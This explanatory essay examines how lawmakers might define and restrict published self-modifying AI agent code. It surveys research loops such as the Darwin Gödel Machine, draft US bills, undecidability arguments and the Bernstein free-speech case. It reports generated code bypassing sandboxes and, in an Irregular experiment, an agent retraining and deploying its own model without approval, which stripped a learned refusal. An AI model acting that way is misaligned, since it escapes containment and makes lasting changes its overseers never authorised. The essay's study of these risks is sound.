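# Legal and practical obstacles to restricting open-source self-modifying agent code

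## What self-modifying agent code is and who publishes it

Self-modifying agent code is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks and can also rewrite parts of itself, keeping the changes for later tasks. The best-known examples are Python programs in public repositories, where anyone can read and download a project's code and its history. Hobbyists, university groups and companies all publish agent programs, and some of the researchers who build self-modifying agents warn that such systems could one day change faster than people can check them. Anyone who wants to restrict the code because of such worries has to state what the restriction covers, decide whether it forbids publishing or running the code, fit it to free-speech, export and European law, and deal with the copies that people already have. Each of these steps depends on what the code does and how it reaches the public.

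### Models, scaffolds and agents

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. A model cannot open a file or run a program on its own. To do so it needs a scaffold, the ordinary code and written prompts around the model that assemble its input, read its output, carry out the commands in that output and feed the results back. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where "harness" means scaffold. The model and scaffold together make an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets it act through tools.

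Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of available tools. The model outputs a command, such as a search for a function name, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result. The model then outputs an edit, then a command to run the tests, and so on until it signals that the job is finished. The scaffold is itself a folder of files, so an agent that can edit files in any folder can also edit the scaffold, which is all that self-modification requires.

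How much an agent can change varies. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey, order the possible targets by depth, roughly as follows:

- Prompts and stored skills: the written instructions that the model receives, notes from earlier tasks, small reusable procedures. These are mostly text, and a person can read and delete them.
- Scaffold code: the program that determines when to call the model, which tools to offer it and what to do with the answer.
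- Model weights: changing these means further training, and the result is a new set of numbers that nobody can read line by line.

A deeper change affects more of the agent's decisions, and Zhou and colleagues note that it is also harder to trace or undo. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide the agent into two parts instead of three: the weights and the scaffold, which includes the prompts. Nearly all the published code discussed below modifies only the scaffold. There is also work on modifying the weights. *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, an article on the news site The Decoder, mentions M2.7, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax that reportedly improved its own training process over more than 100 autonomous rounds.

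Zhou and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving only if it changes one of its own components, derives the change from its own coding experience, reuses the change later, and performs better because of it. An agent that repairs a failing patch for a customer changes only the patch, so this work is not self-modification, even if the same agent also modifies itself. The performance condition is one of several reasons the category is hard to define in law, because establishing it requires comparing the agent before and after the change, and reading the source code is not enough.

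### One turn of the loop

The clearest worked example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber from 2003: a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for realistic programs, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, put tests in their place. Their run begins with a single simple agent that has two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each iteration then goes like this:

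1. Pick a version. The program draws a "parent" from an archive of earlier versions. A high score raises a version's chances, and having many children already lowers them, but no version's chance falls to zero.
2. Propose an edit. The model reads the logs of the parent's test attempts and describes one feature that the agent should gain.
3. Make the edit. The parent receives that description as if it were a customer's request and implements it in its own codebase, which produces a new version.
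4. Run tests. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough it goes on to a larger set, up to 200 tasks for the strongest versions.
5. Keep or discard. Versions that fail to compile, or that have lost the ability to edit code, go in the bin. All others join the archive, including those that score below their parent.

Step 5 can keep versions that do worse than their parents, and the ancestry of the best agent in the main run includes two of them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each new version replaced the last, the results were worse. Gains tapered off early in another variant, where the original agent made all the edits and never benefited from them.

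The agent's edits were mundane. It gained a way to view a file by line range and to replace one string instead of overwriting the whole file. Later versions made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. The model's weights stayed frozen, as did the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which the researchers wrote by hand. Zhang and colleagues also imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but they left that for future work because training is expensive.

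### From AutoGPT to the Mendel Gödel Machine

The popular history starts in spring 2023 with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two hobbyist projects that ran a language model in a loop. The user gave a goal, and the program prompted the model for tasks, worked through them and prompted it for more. The original BabyAGI is an ancestor of today's agents but a poor example of self-modifying ones, because it updated its to-do list as it ran and left its source code unchanged.

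Self-modification proper arrived that autumn, when a research group published *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023). The group wrote an "improver", a program that takes another program and a measure of its quality, queries a model several times for better versions and returns the best. They then ran the improver on itself. With GPT-4 as the model, the improved improver produced significantly better programs than the original did on a small set of tasks. Zelikman and colleagues noted that this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the model itself had not changed.

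*Gödel Agent* (2024) moved the editing into the computer's working memory. The agent inspects its own variables and replaces its own functions while it runs, a technique programmers call monkey patching, so the modified code need never be saved as a file in a repository. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), usually shortened to SICA, presented an agent that edits its full codebase on disk. The best version so far does the editing for the next round, and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits SICA as the first coding agent to completely merge the agent doing the editing with the agent being edited.

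The Darwin Gödel Machine followed within weeks, and its successors have each changed one part of it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a version by how well its descendants perform, on the theory that a mediocre agent may still produce better ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a step written by people for coding turned failure logs into instructions for the next edit, and the agent could not change that step. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and several universities, makes it editable by putting the part that does tasks (the task agent) and the part that makes edits (the meta agent) into one program and letting the meta agent rewrite both. Earlier systems showed the model one failed attempt at a time before each edit. The Mendel Gödel Machine also compares an agent's attempts at different tasks, or two lineages' attempts at the same task.

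OpenClaw is a hobbyist open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's own computer. It can write new skills for itself and save them for later, which puts it mainly in the first of the three groups above, prompts and skills. Although OpenClaw and the research systems are both called "self-improving", OpenClaw differs considerably because it doesn't use a benchmark to decide what to keep.

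### What the loops have gained

Two benchmarks recur in this literature. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, which people filtered so that every task has a solution. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, though the SICA paper reports that the model struggled to produce novel ideas for changes and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing and lower cost.

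The Darwin Gödel Machine initially solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, and after 80 iterations it solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot set, the starting agent solved 14.2% and the best evolved agent 30.7%. The SWE-bench result roughly matched the best hand-built open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, though closed commercial agents were still ahead. For a regulator, the more interesting result is that the improvement carried over when Zhang and colleagues changed the model. The run had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The improvement is therefore in the scaffold, and someone who downloads the evolved version gets it without repeating the run, which took about two weeks.

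Hyperagents had a broader test, with five runs for each method:

| Task area | Starting agent | After self-modification | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (full Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307, Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.630, an existing reviewer agent |
| Writing reward functions for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348, the default reward function |
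| Grading olympiad mathematics | 0.0 | 0.610 | 0.670, an existing grading agent |

The system's gains look a little larger than they are because the starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review and on grading for giving answers in the wrong format. Part of the improvement therefore came from learning the right format. When the researchers customised the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand for paper review and robotics, it scored 0.590 and 0.348. Hyperagents scored higher on both, but the differences were not statistically significant.

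In a transfer experiment, Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their meta agents, and had them build graders for olympiad mathematics, a task they had never seen. The median improvement over 50 iterations was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the original, unevolved meta agent. Transferring the meta agent without its task agent still gave 0.620. So the runs had produced a better procedure for making improvements, and that procedure is a set of files that one person can give to another. The Hyperagents paper states that, with fixed tasks, frozen closed models and fixed evaluation rules, the results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

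Both of those projects depended on commercial models that their makers serve over the internet, but the Mendel Gödel Machine used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, report that its score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3% (their results table, for a 60-task subset, gives 93.2%). The run involved 200 task attempts and 24 self-edits, and took about 40 hours on eight data-centre processors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same model, starting agent and budget. The Mendel Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench was smaller, from 68.3% to 78.3%. When Liu and colleagues moved the scaffold evolved on Polyglot to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type as SWE-bench, it scored 26.7%, up from 16.7% for the unevolved scaffold but far below its Polyglot score. They also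 acknowledge that they could do few repeat runs and that the models' training data may have included some of the public test material.

These figures can't easily be read as a single trend. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) compares the published results, which use different models, task subsets and rules for which version's score to report. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent scored 68.3% on its SWE-bench tasks before it had modified any of its own code, well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score. A newer model probably explains most of that difference. Self-modification then raised the Mendel agent's score by ten points.

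Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, report a contrary result for open models. They tried to run Hyperagents with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but all three produced only empty or broken patches, and the researchers switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model. These preliminary experiments deserve less weight than a full study, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the Mendel result makes self-modification available to anyone with a downloaded model. Model size does not explain the failures, because Qwen3.5-397B has more than ten times as many parameters as the model that Liu and colleagues used. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which failed to improve Hyperagents, scored 96.9% on the full Polyglot set when it ran inside the scaffold that the Mendel loop had already produced.

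The scaffold is the most likely explanation, though this is tentative without a controlled comparison. Hyperagents starts from a deliberately bare agent and tells the model to modify any part of the codebase. The Mendel Gödel Machine starts from an agent that already solves half the Polyglot tasks and gives the model specific failures to compare. A weaker model seems able to use an improved scaffold that it could not yet produce itself. This matters for any rule that treats the published loop and its published output as the same thing.

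Self-modifying agents may not always rely on tests. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) have the model write several edits to the same parent version, compare the resulting code and merge whatever is compatible. The only automatic checks are that the new version still runs and stays within its permitted scope. On 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, their agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley machines scored slightly higher, at 86.7% and 88.3%, but took much longer.

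### Who publishes the code, and why anyone would restrict it

Publishers of self-modifying agent code don't fit neatly into hobbyists, universities and companies. The Darwin Gödel Machine came out of the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the company Sakana AI, and its code is in the first author's personal GitHub account. The same person led Hyperagents during an internship at Meta, and that code is in Meta's research account. STOP had authors at Stanford, Microsoft Research and OpenAI. The Mendel Gödel Machine came from researchers in China and Germany, and its code is also in a personal account. A rule aimed at companies would cover the Hyperagents repository but miss the closely related Darwin Gödel Machine.

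The researchers generally call their releases open source. Strictly, the term applies only to code under a licence that lets anyone use, copy, change and redistribute it for any purpose, and making a repository public does not grant all of those rights. A law that restricts only "open-source" code would therefore miss code that anyone can download but that has no such licence.

The reasons for restricting this code come largely from the people who build it. Zhang and colleagues warn in the Darwin paper that a loop which optimises only for a benchmark could introduce vulnerabilities or unwanted behaviour and amplify them over generations, while the code becomes harder for people to understand. Liu and colleagues add that a bad self-edit, unlike a single bad answer, can persist in every later descendant, and that the same capability could help someone write malicious software. Concern about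 sandboxes, the isolated environments that keep a program away from the rest of the computer, goes back to STOP, which measured how often the generated code bypassed one.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents their run produced, and they suggest that a self-modification loop could in principle optimise for safety as well as test scores. But they ran everything in sandboxes with time limits, as did the Hyperagents and Mendel Gödel Machine teams. Liu and colleagues discourage people from running evolved agents outside such an environment, though they cannot prevent it, because the sandbox is a setting in the published code and anyone who downloads the code can remove it.

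## Writing a legal definition of self-improving software

The sample clause below is an illustration, not a text that any legislature has considered:

> No person shall (A) publish or (B) run software designed to modify its own source code, without human approval of each change, to improve its performance.

Version A forbids publishing and version B forbids running, but both depend on the same definition. A defence lawyer could challenge that definition, although at first it seems to describe the Darwin Gödel Machine fairly well.

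If a law defines self-improving software as a program that modifies "its own" source code, a lawyer could argue that the Darwin Gödel Machine's repository contains no such program. The outer program never changes, and the agents only write modified copies of themselves. Adding "or a copy of itself" to the definition would resolve most of this problem.

The term "source code" is a bigger problem. A survey by Zhou and colleagues sorts 108 published methods by the part of the agent that each mainly changes. It lists 43 that change the architecture, meaning the scaffold's control code and how it organises work. Another 51 change what the survey calls assets (memory, skills, tools and context), and 14 change the model's weights. Some tools are code, so the clause would cover more than those 43 methods, but a strict reading could still leave out about half of the field. Gödel Agent, which edits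 itself in runtime memory, might also fall outside the clause.

The easiest condition to evade is that the software must be designed to change itself without human approval of each change. A publisher can add a prompt, on by default, that asks the user to confirm every edit. The published program then falls outside the definition, but anyone who downloads it can delete the prompt in a minute. The definition Zhou and colleagues use has no such condition, so an agent can count as self-evolving even when a person approves its updates.

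### What lawmakers have written

Several members of Congress have proposed statutory language for self-improvement, or something close to it. Most of their proposals concern companies that train very large models.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" partly by a capacity to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could plausibly get around human control. That term matters only for the studies and plans that the Department of Energy would prepare for Congress. Developers' duties depend instead on whether a system is "advanced", meaning that its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of advanced systems would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on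 request. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, and "deploy" includes open-source release.

A scaffold involves no training, so there is no figure to compare with the threshold. The bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, and a prosecutor might argue that this includes a hobbyist who attaches a scaffold to a large commercial model. But publishing the scaffold gives nobody access to the model, so the argument looks weak.

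Representative Jay Obernolte's texts use similar thresholds and define no term for self-improvement. His June 2026 discussion draft for the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), opens with twenty definitions. The closest is its general definition of AI, which includes systems that can "improve performance when exposed to datasets", a description of ordinary machine learning. The draft also defines an AI model as a set of weights, which excludes scaffolds, and counts a developer as a "frontier developer" only if it has more than $50 million in yearly revenue.

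Obernolte's later bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies its main transparency duties only to developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so a later administration could not extend the duties to hobbyists on its own.

Two June 2026 amendments to the same bill mention self-improvement directly. Representative Bob Latta's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create an antitrust exemption allowing rival companies to share information about certain AI risks, or agree to delay or limit a release. One of the listed risks is that AI might improve itself autonomously or "substantially facilitate the autonomous improvement" of AI capabilities. Such improvement counts only if it creates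 a reasonable risk of help with weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or people losing the ability to control the system.

Read alone, "substantially facilitate" could describe an agent loop published by a hobbyist, but Latta's amendment imposes no duty on the hobbyist. At most, two hosting platforms could agree to limit a release after written notice to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission.

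Representative Brad Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would widen one of the bill's definitions to include any AI process that "may possess" certain properties. These include "indicator properties of ambition", with "recursively self-improving AI" listed as an example alongside misalignment and hacking. The amendment does not define "recursively self-improving AI". Sherman's concern is clearer in a separate bill, which the Office of Rep. Sherman presents in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* as a response to the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives. A programmer would struggle to apply the amendment's wording to a repository. The wording has no size threshold, so its effect on a hobbyist would depend on how the rest of the bill uses the widened term.

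The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, mentions self-improvement in its title but not in its operative text. That text refers instead to an AI system's capability to carry out AI research and development "autonomously", or to help with it. The legislation tracker OurCongress lists the bill as introduced on 27 August and in committee (*H.R. 10180*, 2026).

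The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology assess trends in that capability. Developers of frontier systems who sign an agreement with the institute for testing before release would have to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind the new system was carried out by AI. This could include an estimate of how much happened without human review. An estimate of degree suits a bill about measurement, but the bill doesn't draw the line between lawful and unlawful that a prohibition needs.

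The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Obernolte's two texts would bind large developers, the Whitesides bill would provide for measurement, and Latta's amendment would permit cooperation. None of these would stop a hobbyist from publishing or running a self-improvement loop. Garcia and Tursman, in a handbook on legal definitions of AI for the policy organisation Aspen Digital, observe that companion terms such as "developer" often affect who has to comply more than the definition of AI does. The computing and revenue thresholds have that effect in these bills. A drafter who wants to reach hobbyists has to drop the thresholds, and the law's reach then depends entirely on how it describes the software.

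Congress can still delegate such definitions expressly, and the FRONTIER Act would do so by having an official set the criteria for a "substantial modification". Without such a delegation, a court will decide what "improve its performance" means, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The handbook goes a little too far when it warns that the decision stops legislators from leaving such definitions to agencies.

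### Eight programs

Once the thresholds are gone, a drafter can define self-improving software by its mechanism, by its effect on capability, or by what people intended and permitted. A fixed set of programs makes it easier to compare the results. Suppose the aim is to cover agents that can change their own scaffold and keep the change. The set contains three proper targets and five programs that a restriction should leave alone:

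- BabyAGI and AutoGPT, in their 2023 versions. AutoGPT could write and run small programs for the user's task, but rewriting its own source was not part of the loop in either project. Neither is a target.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, which are both targets.
- A just-in-time compiler, a component of every major web browser. It translates a program into machine code while the program runs, then retranslates the busiest parts to make them faster.
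- A package manager, a tool that installs other software, which from time to time replaces its own files with a newer release.
- A hyperparameter tuner. It tries out settings for training a model, such as how large a step to take at each update, and keeps the ones that score best.
- A general coding assistant that its user has pointed at its own repository and allowed to apply its edits. Nobody built the assistant for this, but in this set-up it is a target.

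The mechanism test covers any program that changes its own code or a copy of it, in whatever form, and continues to use the result. The effect test covers any program that makes an AI system more capable without a person directing each change.

Section 502 of the California Penal Code is an existing model for a test based on intent and permission. It makes it a crime to knowingly introduce a "computer contaminant" into a computer. The term, which is meant for viruses and worms, covers instructions designed to alter, destroy, record or send information on a computer without the intent or permission of the information's owner. The table applies all three tests and the sample clause to the eight programs.

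| Program | Target? | Mechanism | Effect | Intent and permission | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAGI (2023) | No | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| AutoGPT (2023) | No | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | In | In | Wrongly out | In |
| Hyperagents | Yes | In | In | Wrongly out | In |
| Just-in-time compiler | No | Wrongly in | Out | Out | Out |
| Self-updating package manager | No | Wrongly in | Out | Out | Wrongly in |
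| Hyperparameter tuner | No | Out | Wrongly in | Out | Out |
| Coding assistant on its own repository | Yes | In | In | Wrongly out | Wrongly out |
| **Wrong inclusions** | | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Omissions** | | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The compiler counts as self-modifying only if the running program and the compiler inside it are one piece of software, and the Darwin Gödel Machine falls under the sample clause only if a modified copy counts as "its own" code. The totals also don't reflect how common each kind of program is. The package manager is counted as one wrong inclusion, but it represents all software that updates itself in the background, which is far more common than self-modifying agents. The sample clause covers package managers because many run directly from source code, new releases usually improve something, and automatic updates install without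 approval.

The effect test would probably make the worst law, although it looks best in the table. The tuner represents nearly all of machine learning, since any training run improves an AI system through many small changes that no person directs. The test also makes a program's legal status depend on how well it works. Hyperagents failed with the three open models that Roesner and Kohno tried, so whether the same repository met the definition would depend on which model its user connected.

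Measuring the effect brings further choices. Zhou and colleagues define the gain from a change as an average difference in scores:

ΔJ = E[ s(A′, q; B) − s(A, q; B) ], with each task q drawn from a set D

A is the agent before the change, A′ is the agent after it, s is the score, and B is a budget of computing or money that is the same for both. A statute would have to specify the tasks, D, and the budget, B, because whether a change counts as an improvement can depend on either. For example, the scaffold that the Mendel Gödel Machine evolved on Polyglot gained far less on SWE-bench Pro. The survey also counts better efficiency as an improvement. A law that did the same might again cover the just-in-time compiler, because it also makes AI software run faster.

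The permission test fails in the opposite direction, because it covers none of the eight programs. Unlike the victim of a virus, a hobbyist who runs the Darwin Gödel Machine wants the files on their computer to change. The "intrusion software" entry in export-control lists has a similar gap, because it concerns getting past a computer's defences. A useful permission test has to require permission from someone other than the owner, or require it for each change, as the sample clause does.

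A more careful text could cover software that calls an AI model to change the software's own code, or a copy of it, and keeps the result for later tasks without a person's approval. This definition classifies all eight programs correctly, but it was written with those eight in mind. It would still miss an agent that rewrites only its stored notes and skills, and software with an approval prompt that can be removed.

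It would also miss the loop's output. Someone could run the Darwin Gödel Machine privately and publish only the best evolved scaffold, which keeps its gains without the loop and looks like any other coding agent.

### Self-modification that nobody designed

All these definitions are easiest to apply when somebody has built or set up a program to change itself. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an experiment in which nobody had done this.

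The researchers used the same open-weight model to power a coding agent and an application that translated plain-language requests into an invented query language. The application initially scored 0% on held-out test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the source of the problem, trained it further and deployed the result, which then powered both the application and future copies of the agent.

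The set-up made this outcome fairly likely, since no model could have known the invented language and the agents had access to training tools. Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose training when they had these tools, and less likely when the researchers provided a clear fix in the application's code. Even capable models did not reliably complete the whole update. The experiment therefore shows that unrequested self-modification can happen in ordinary maintenance work, but does not measure how often. Further tests also found side effects. The retrained model could reproduce sensitive information it had absorbed, and self-modification removed a refusal the model had learned.

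The sample clause would not apply, because nobody designed the agent to modify itself and the agent changed weights rather than source code. A permission test would be inconclusive, because the owner had given the agent all the access it used and had asked for a working system, but had never approved a new model. Irregular similarly argues that training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering steps, but together can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised.

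For cases like this one, defining the software may be the wrong place to start. Garcia and Tursman recommend that drafters consider leaving the technology undefined and regulating the conduct or the harm instead. For instance, a rule could require a named person to approve any replacement model before other people use it, whether a person or a program trained it. Such a rule would have applied to a company in Irregular's scenario, but it would not cover a repository that contains a self-improvement loop, so it is an alternative to restricting the code.

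### Why no scanner can settle the question

A definition would be easier to enforce if a program could read any repository and report whether the definition applies, but no such program can be right every time. In a theorem published in 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the results it computes have a given property, unless that property holds for all programs or for none.

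Self-modification isn't quite a property of this kind, because it depends on the program's own text as well as on its results. An argument that the computer scientist Fred Cohen made about viruses in 1984 fits it better. Suppose someone has built a perfect scanner, which always finishes and always answers correctly whether a program will rewrite its own source code. Anyone could then write the following program, P:

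1. Run the scanner on P.
2. If the answer is "self-modifying", stop without changing anything.
3. If the answer is "not self-modifying", rewrite P's source code and save the result.

P can get its own text by reading its own file, as coding agents routinely do, and run the scanner on it. If the scanner labels P "self-modifying", P stops without modifying anything, so the label is wrong. If the scanner labels P "not self-modifying", P rewrites itself, so that label is wrong too. The scanner has no other option, so a perfect scanner cannot exist. In Cohen's version, P infects another program instead of rewriting itself.

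The argument does not rule out imperfect scanners. Antivirus software is useful even though Cohen's result applies to it, and a scanner could easily recognise an unaltered copy of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Agents pose a more practical difficulty than P. The behaviour of the coding assistant in the table depends on the folder the user selects, the instruction the user types and the output of a model that may run on another company's servers. None of these is in the repository, so even a very good scanner could examine only part of what determines the assistant's behaviour.

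A law doesn't need a perfect scanner, because a court only has to decide about the program in the case before it. The court can also use evidence that a scanner would not have, including the documentation, the history of changes, the publisher's own description and testimony from people who ran the code. For example, "Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" describes how its system modifies itself. If the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt, the defendant is acquitted, but the law still works in other cases.

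The impossibility result matters more for automatic enforcement. Complying with a duty to block every self-modifying program at upload, with liability for each miss, would take a filter that nobody can build. A platform could avoid misses only by also blocking a lot of lawful software.

### How clear the wording has to be

Even a definition that judges could apply may be too unclear for a criminal law. US courts strike down a statute as void for vagueness if it does not give an ordinary person fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it is so lacking in standards that it encourages seriously discriminatory enforcement. The most useful recent ruling concerns a 2018 New Jersey law that made it a crime to give certain digital files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. The law covers files that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make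 a firearm or a part of one. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that nobody could know what "may be used" covers, because a file that one programmer can use is useless to another.

Judge Krause (2026), writing for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected the argument in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The company's separate free-speech claim also failed. The statute covers only computer-aided design files and other code or instructions that people store and display as a digital model, which excludes the vast majority of code. Of those files, it covers only the ones with a particular function. That function is a property of the file and does not depend on the skill of the person who opens it.

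Krause also relied on a distinction from an earlier Supreme Court case. A law is vague if nobody can tell which fact the prosecution has to prove, but not merely because that fact is sometimes hard to prove. Courts and juries regularly decide difficult technical questions, and the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt addresses the close cases. Cohen's argument also does not make a restriction on self-modifying code void, since a question can be definite even if it is undecidable.

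Sherman's wording would do badly under this approach if a criminal penalty depended on it. Although "may possess" resembles "may be used", a court can find out whether a file makes a printer produce a gun, while it is hard to think of evidence that would show that software has an indicator property of ambition.

The sample clause is only partly definite. A court can establish from files and logs whether a program modified its source code. However, "improve its performance" is unclear until the law names a measure. Much of SICA's early gain, for example, came from faster editing and lower cost, which may not count as better performance. "Approval of each change" is also unclear, because a researcher who starts a run of 80 iterations could be said to have approved all of the edits or none of them. A drafter could define both phrases, but the longer text would give people more places to look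 for loopholes.

If a definition borrowed New Jersey's phrase and covered software that "may be used to" modify its own source code, it would include almost every general coding agent, because nearly all of them can edit their own scaffold. It would probably also include the 2023 version of AutoGPT. The phrase covers much less in New Jersey's law because very few files can make a printer produce a gun. The wording would probably be clear enough, since an agent either can edit its own files or can't, and it would cover the coding assistant that the sample clause misses. But a drafter who wants to exclude ordinary coding agents has to keep "designed to", and a prosecutor then has to prove the purpose from the documentation, the default settings and the publisher's description of the program.

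## Deciding whether published code counts as speech

Version A of the sample clause forbids people to publish certain software. In a US court, the first argument would be about whether the First Amendment applies to publishing that software, a question lawyers call coverage. If it does apply, the next question is protection, or whether the law restricting publication must be struck down. A covered act can still be restricted. In 1968, for example, the Supreme Court assumed that a protester was expressing a view when he burned his draft card, but still upheld his conviction.

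If the First Amendment covers publishing a program, the government has to justify a ban, and a judge examines how much speech the ban burdens. Otherwise, a legislature needs only a rational reason for the ban, a test governments rarely fail. The person claiming coverage has to establish it, and federal appeals courts disagree about what that takes for computer code.

### A licence to publish Snuffle

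The disagreement goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who devised an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. According to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a case page from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, he wanted to publish the algorithm, a mathematical paper explaining it and the source code of a program that used it. He also wanted to discuss them at conferences and in classrooms. Federal export rules treated encryption as a weapon, so he had to submit his ideas for government review, register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. Bernstein's own chronology, in *Bernstein v. United States*, begins its account of his dealings with the State Department in June 1992. He sued in February 1995.

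The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled for Bernstein three times. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes her April 1996 ruling as the first to hold that source code is speech under the First Amendment. That December she held that the State Department's rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. The government had by then moved regulation of most encryption to the Commerce Department, and in August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the replacement rules.

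On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, affirmed her decision by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, found that the rules operated as a licensing scheme for publication. She first had to decide whether encryption source code was expression. By Krause's account of the opinion, she concluded that it was because source code, unlike object code, is meant for people to read, and because the evidence showed that cryptographers used it to communicate. They stated hypotheses precisely in code, tested them and let colleagues check the work.

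Fletcher accepted that some uses of source code are not expressive. Her conclusion concerned encryption source code "as employed by those in the field of cryptography" and depended on evidence about that field. Bernstein's lawyers had filed more than a dozen sworn declarations in July 1996, including ones from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman and Peter Junger, a law professor who would soon bring his own case. Fletcher expressed no opinion on object code because the record contained nothing about its expressive uses.

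The other two judges put more weight on what the code does. Judge Bright joined the majority but added that source code also controls computers and in that respect has no claim to protection. Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code "a building tool". He argued that academics might share it to show colleagues the machine they had built, but that its ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

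### How Bernstein's case ended

The 1999 victory never took effect. The Department of Justice announced that the export rules would remain in force until the court issued its mandate, the formal order that puts a judgment into effect, and that a request for rehearing would delay the mandate further. The government requested a rehearing in June. On 30 September, Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered a rehearing before a larger panel in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* and withdrew the May opinion. A withdrawn opinion binds no court, but a judge can still find its reasoning persuasive, and Krause calls this one "nonetheless illuminating".

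The larger panel never heard the case. On 14 January 2000 the government issued looser rules, and twelve days later the court sent the case back to the original three judges, as Bernstein's lawyer told supporters (Cohn (2000), in *Bernstein case remanded to panel*). According to EFF, both sides then advised the judges to return the case to Patel, and the judges did so in April. Bernstein filed a new complaint in January 2002 because he still considered the revised rules too burdensome.

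At a hearing that October, the government's lawyer said officials would not enforce several parts of those rules. Researchers working together at a conference, for instance, would not have to email the government every time they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these assurances and ended the case in 2003.

Published accounts differ on the grounds for that ending. The Clearinghouse states that Patel granted summary judgment to the government on 8 July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had no sufficient injury. According to a summary on Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, she dismissed the case as unripe, meaning it had come to court too early. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes a passage from her decision that allows Bernstein to return to court "if and when there is a concrete threat of enforcement". This sounds more like ripeness, but the two doctrines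 overlap heavily when a plaintiff challenges a rule that nobody has enforced against him. Either way, Patel did not decide whether the revised rules were constitutional.

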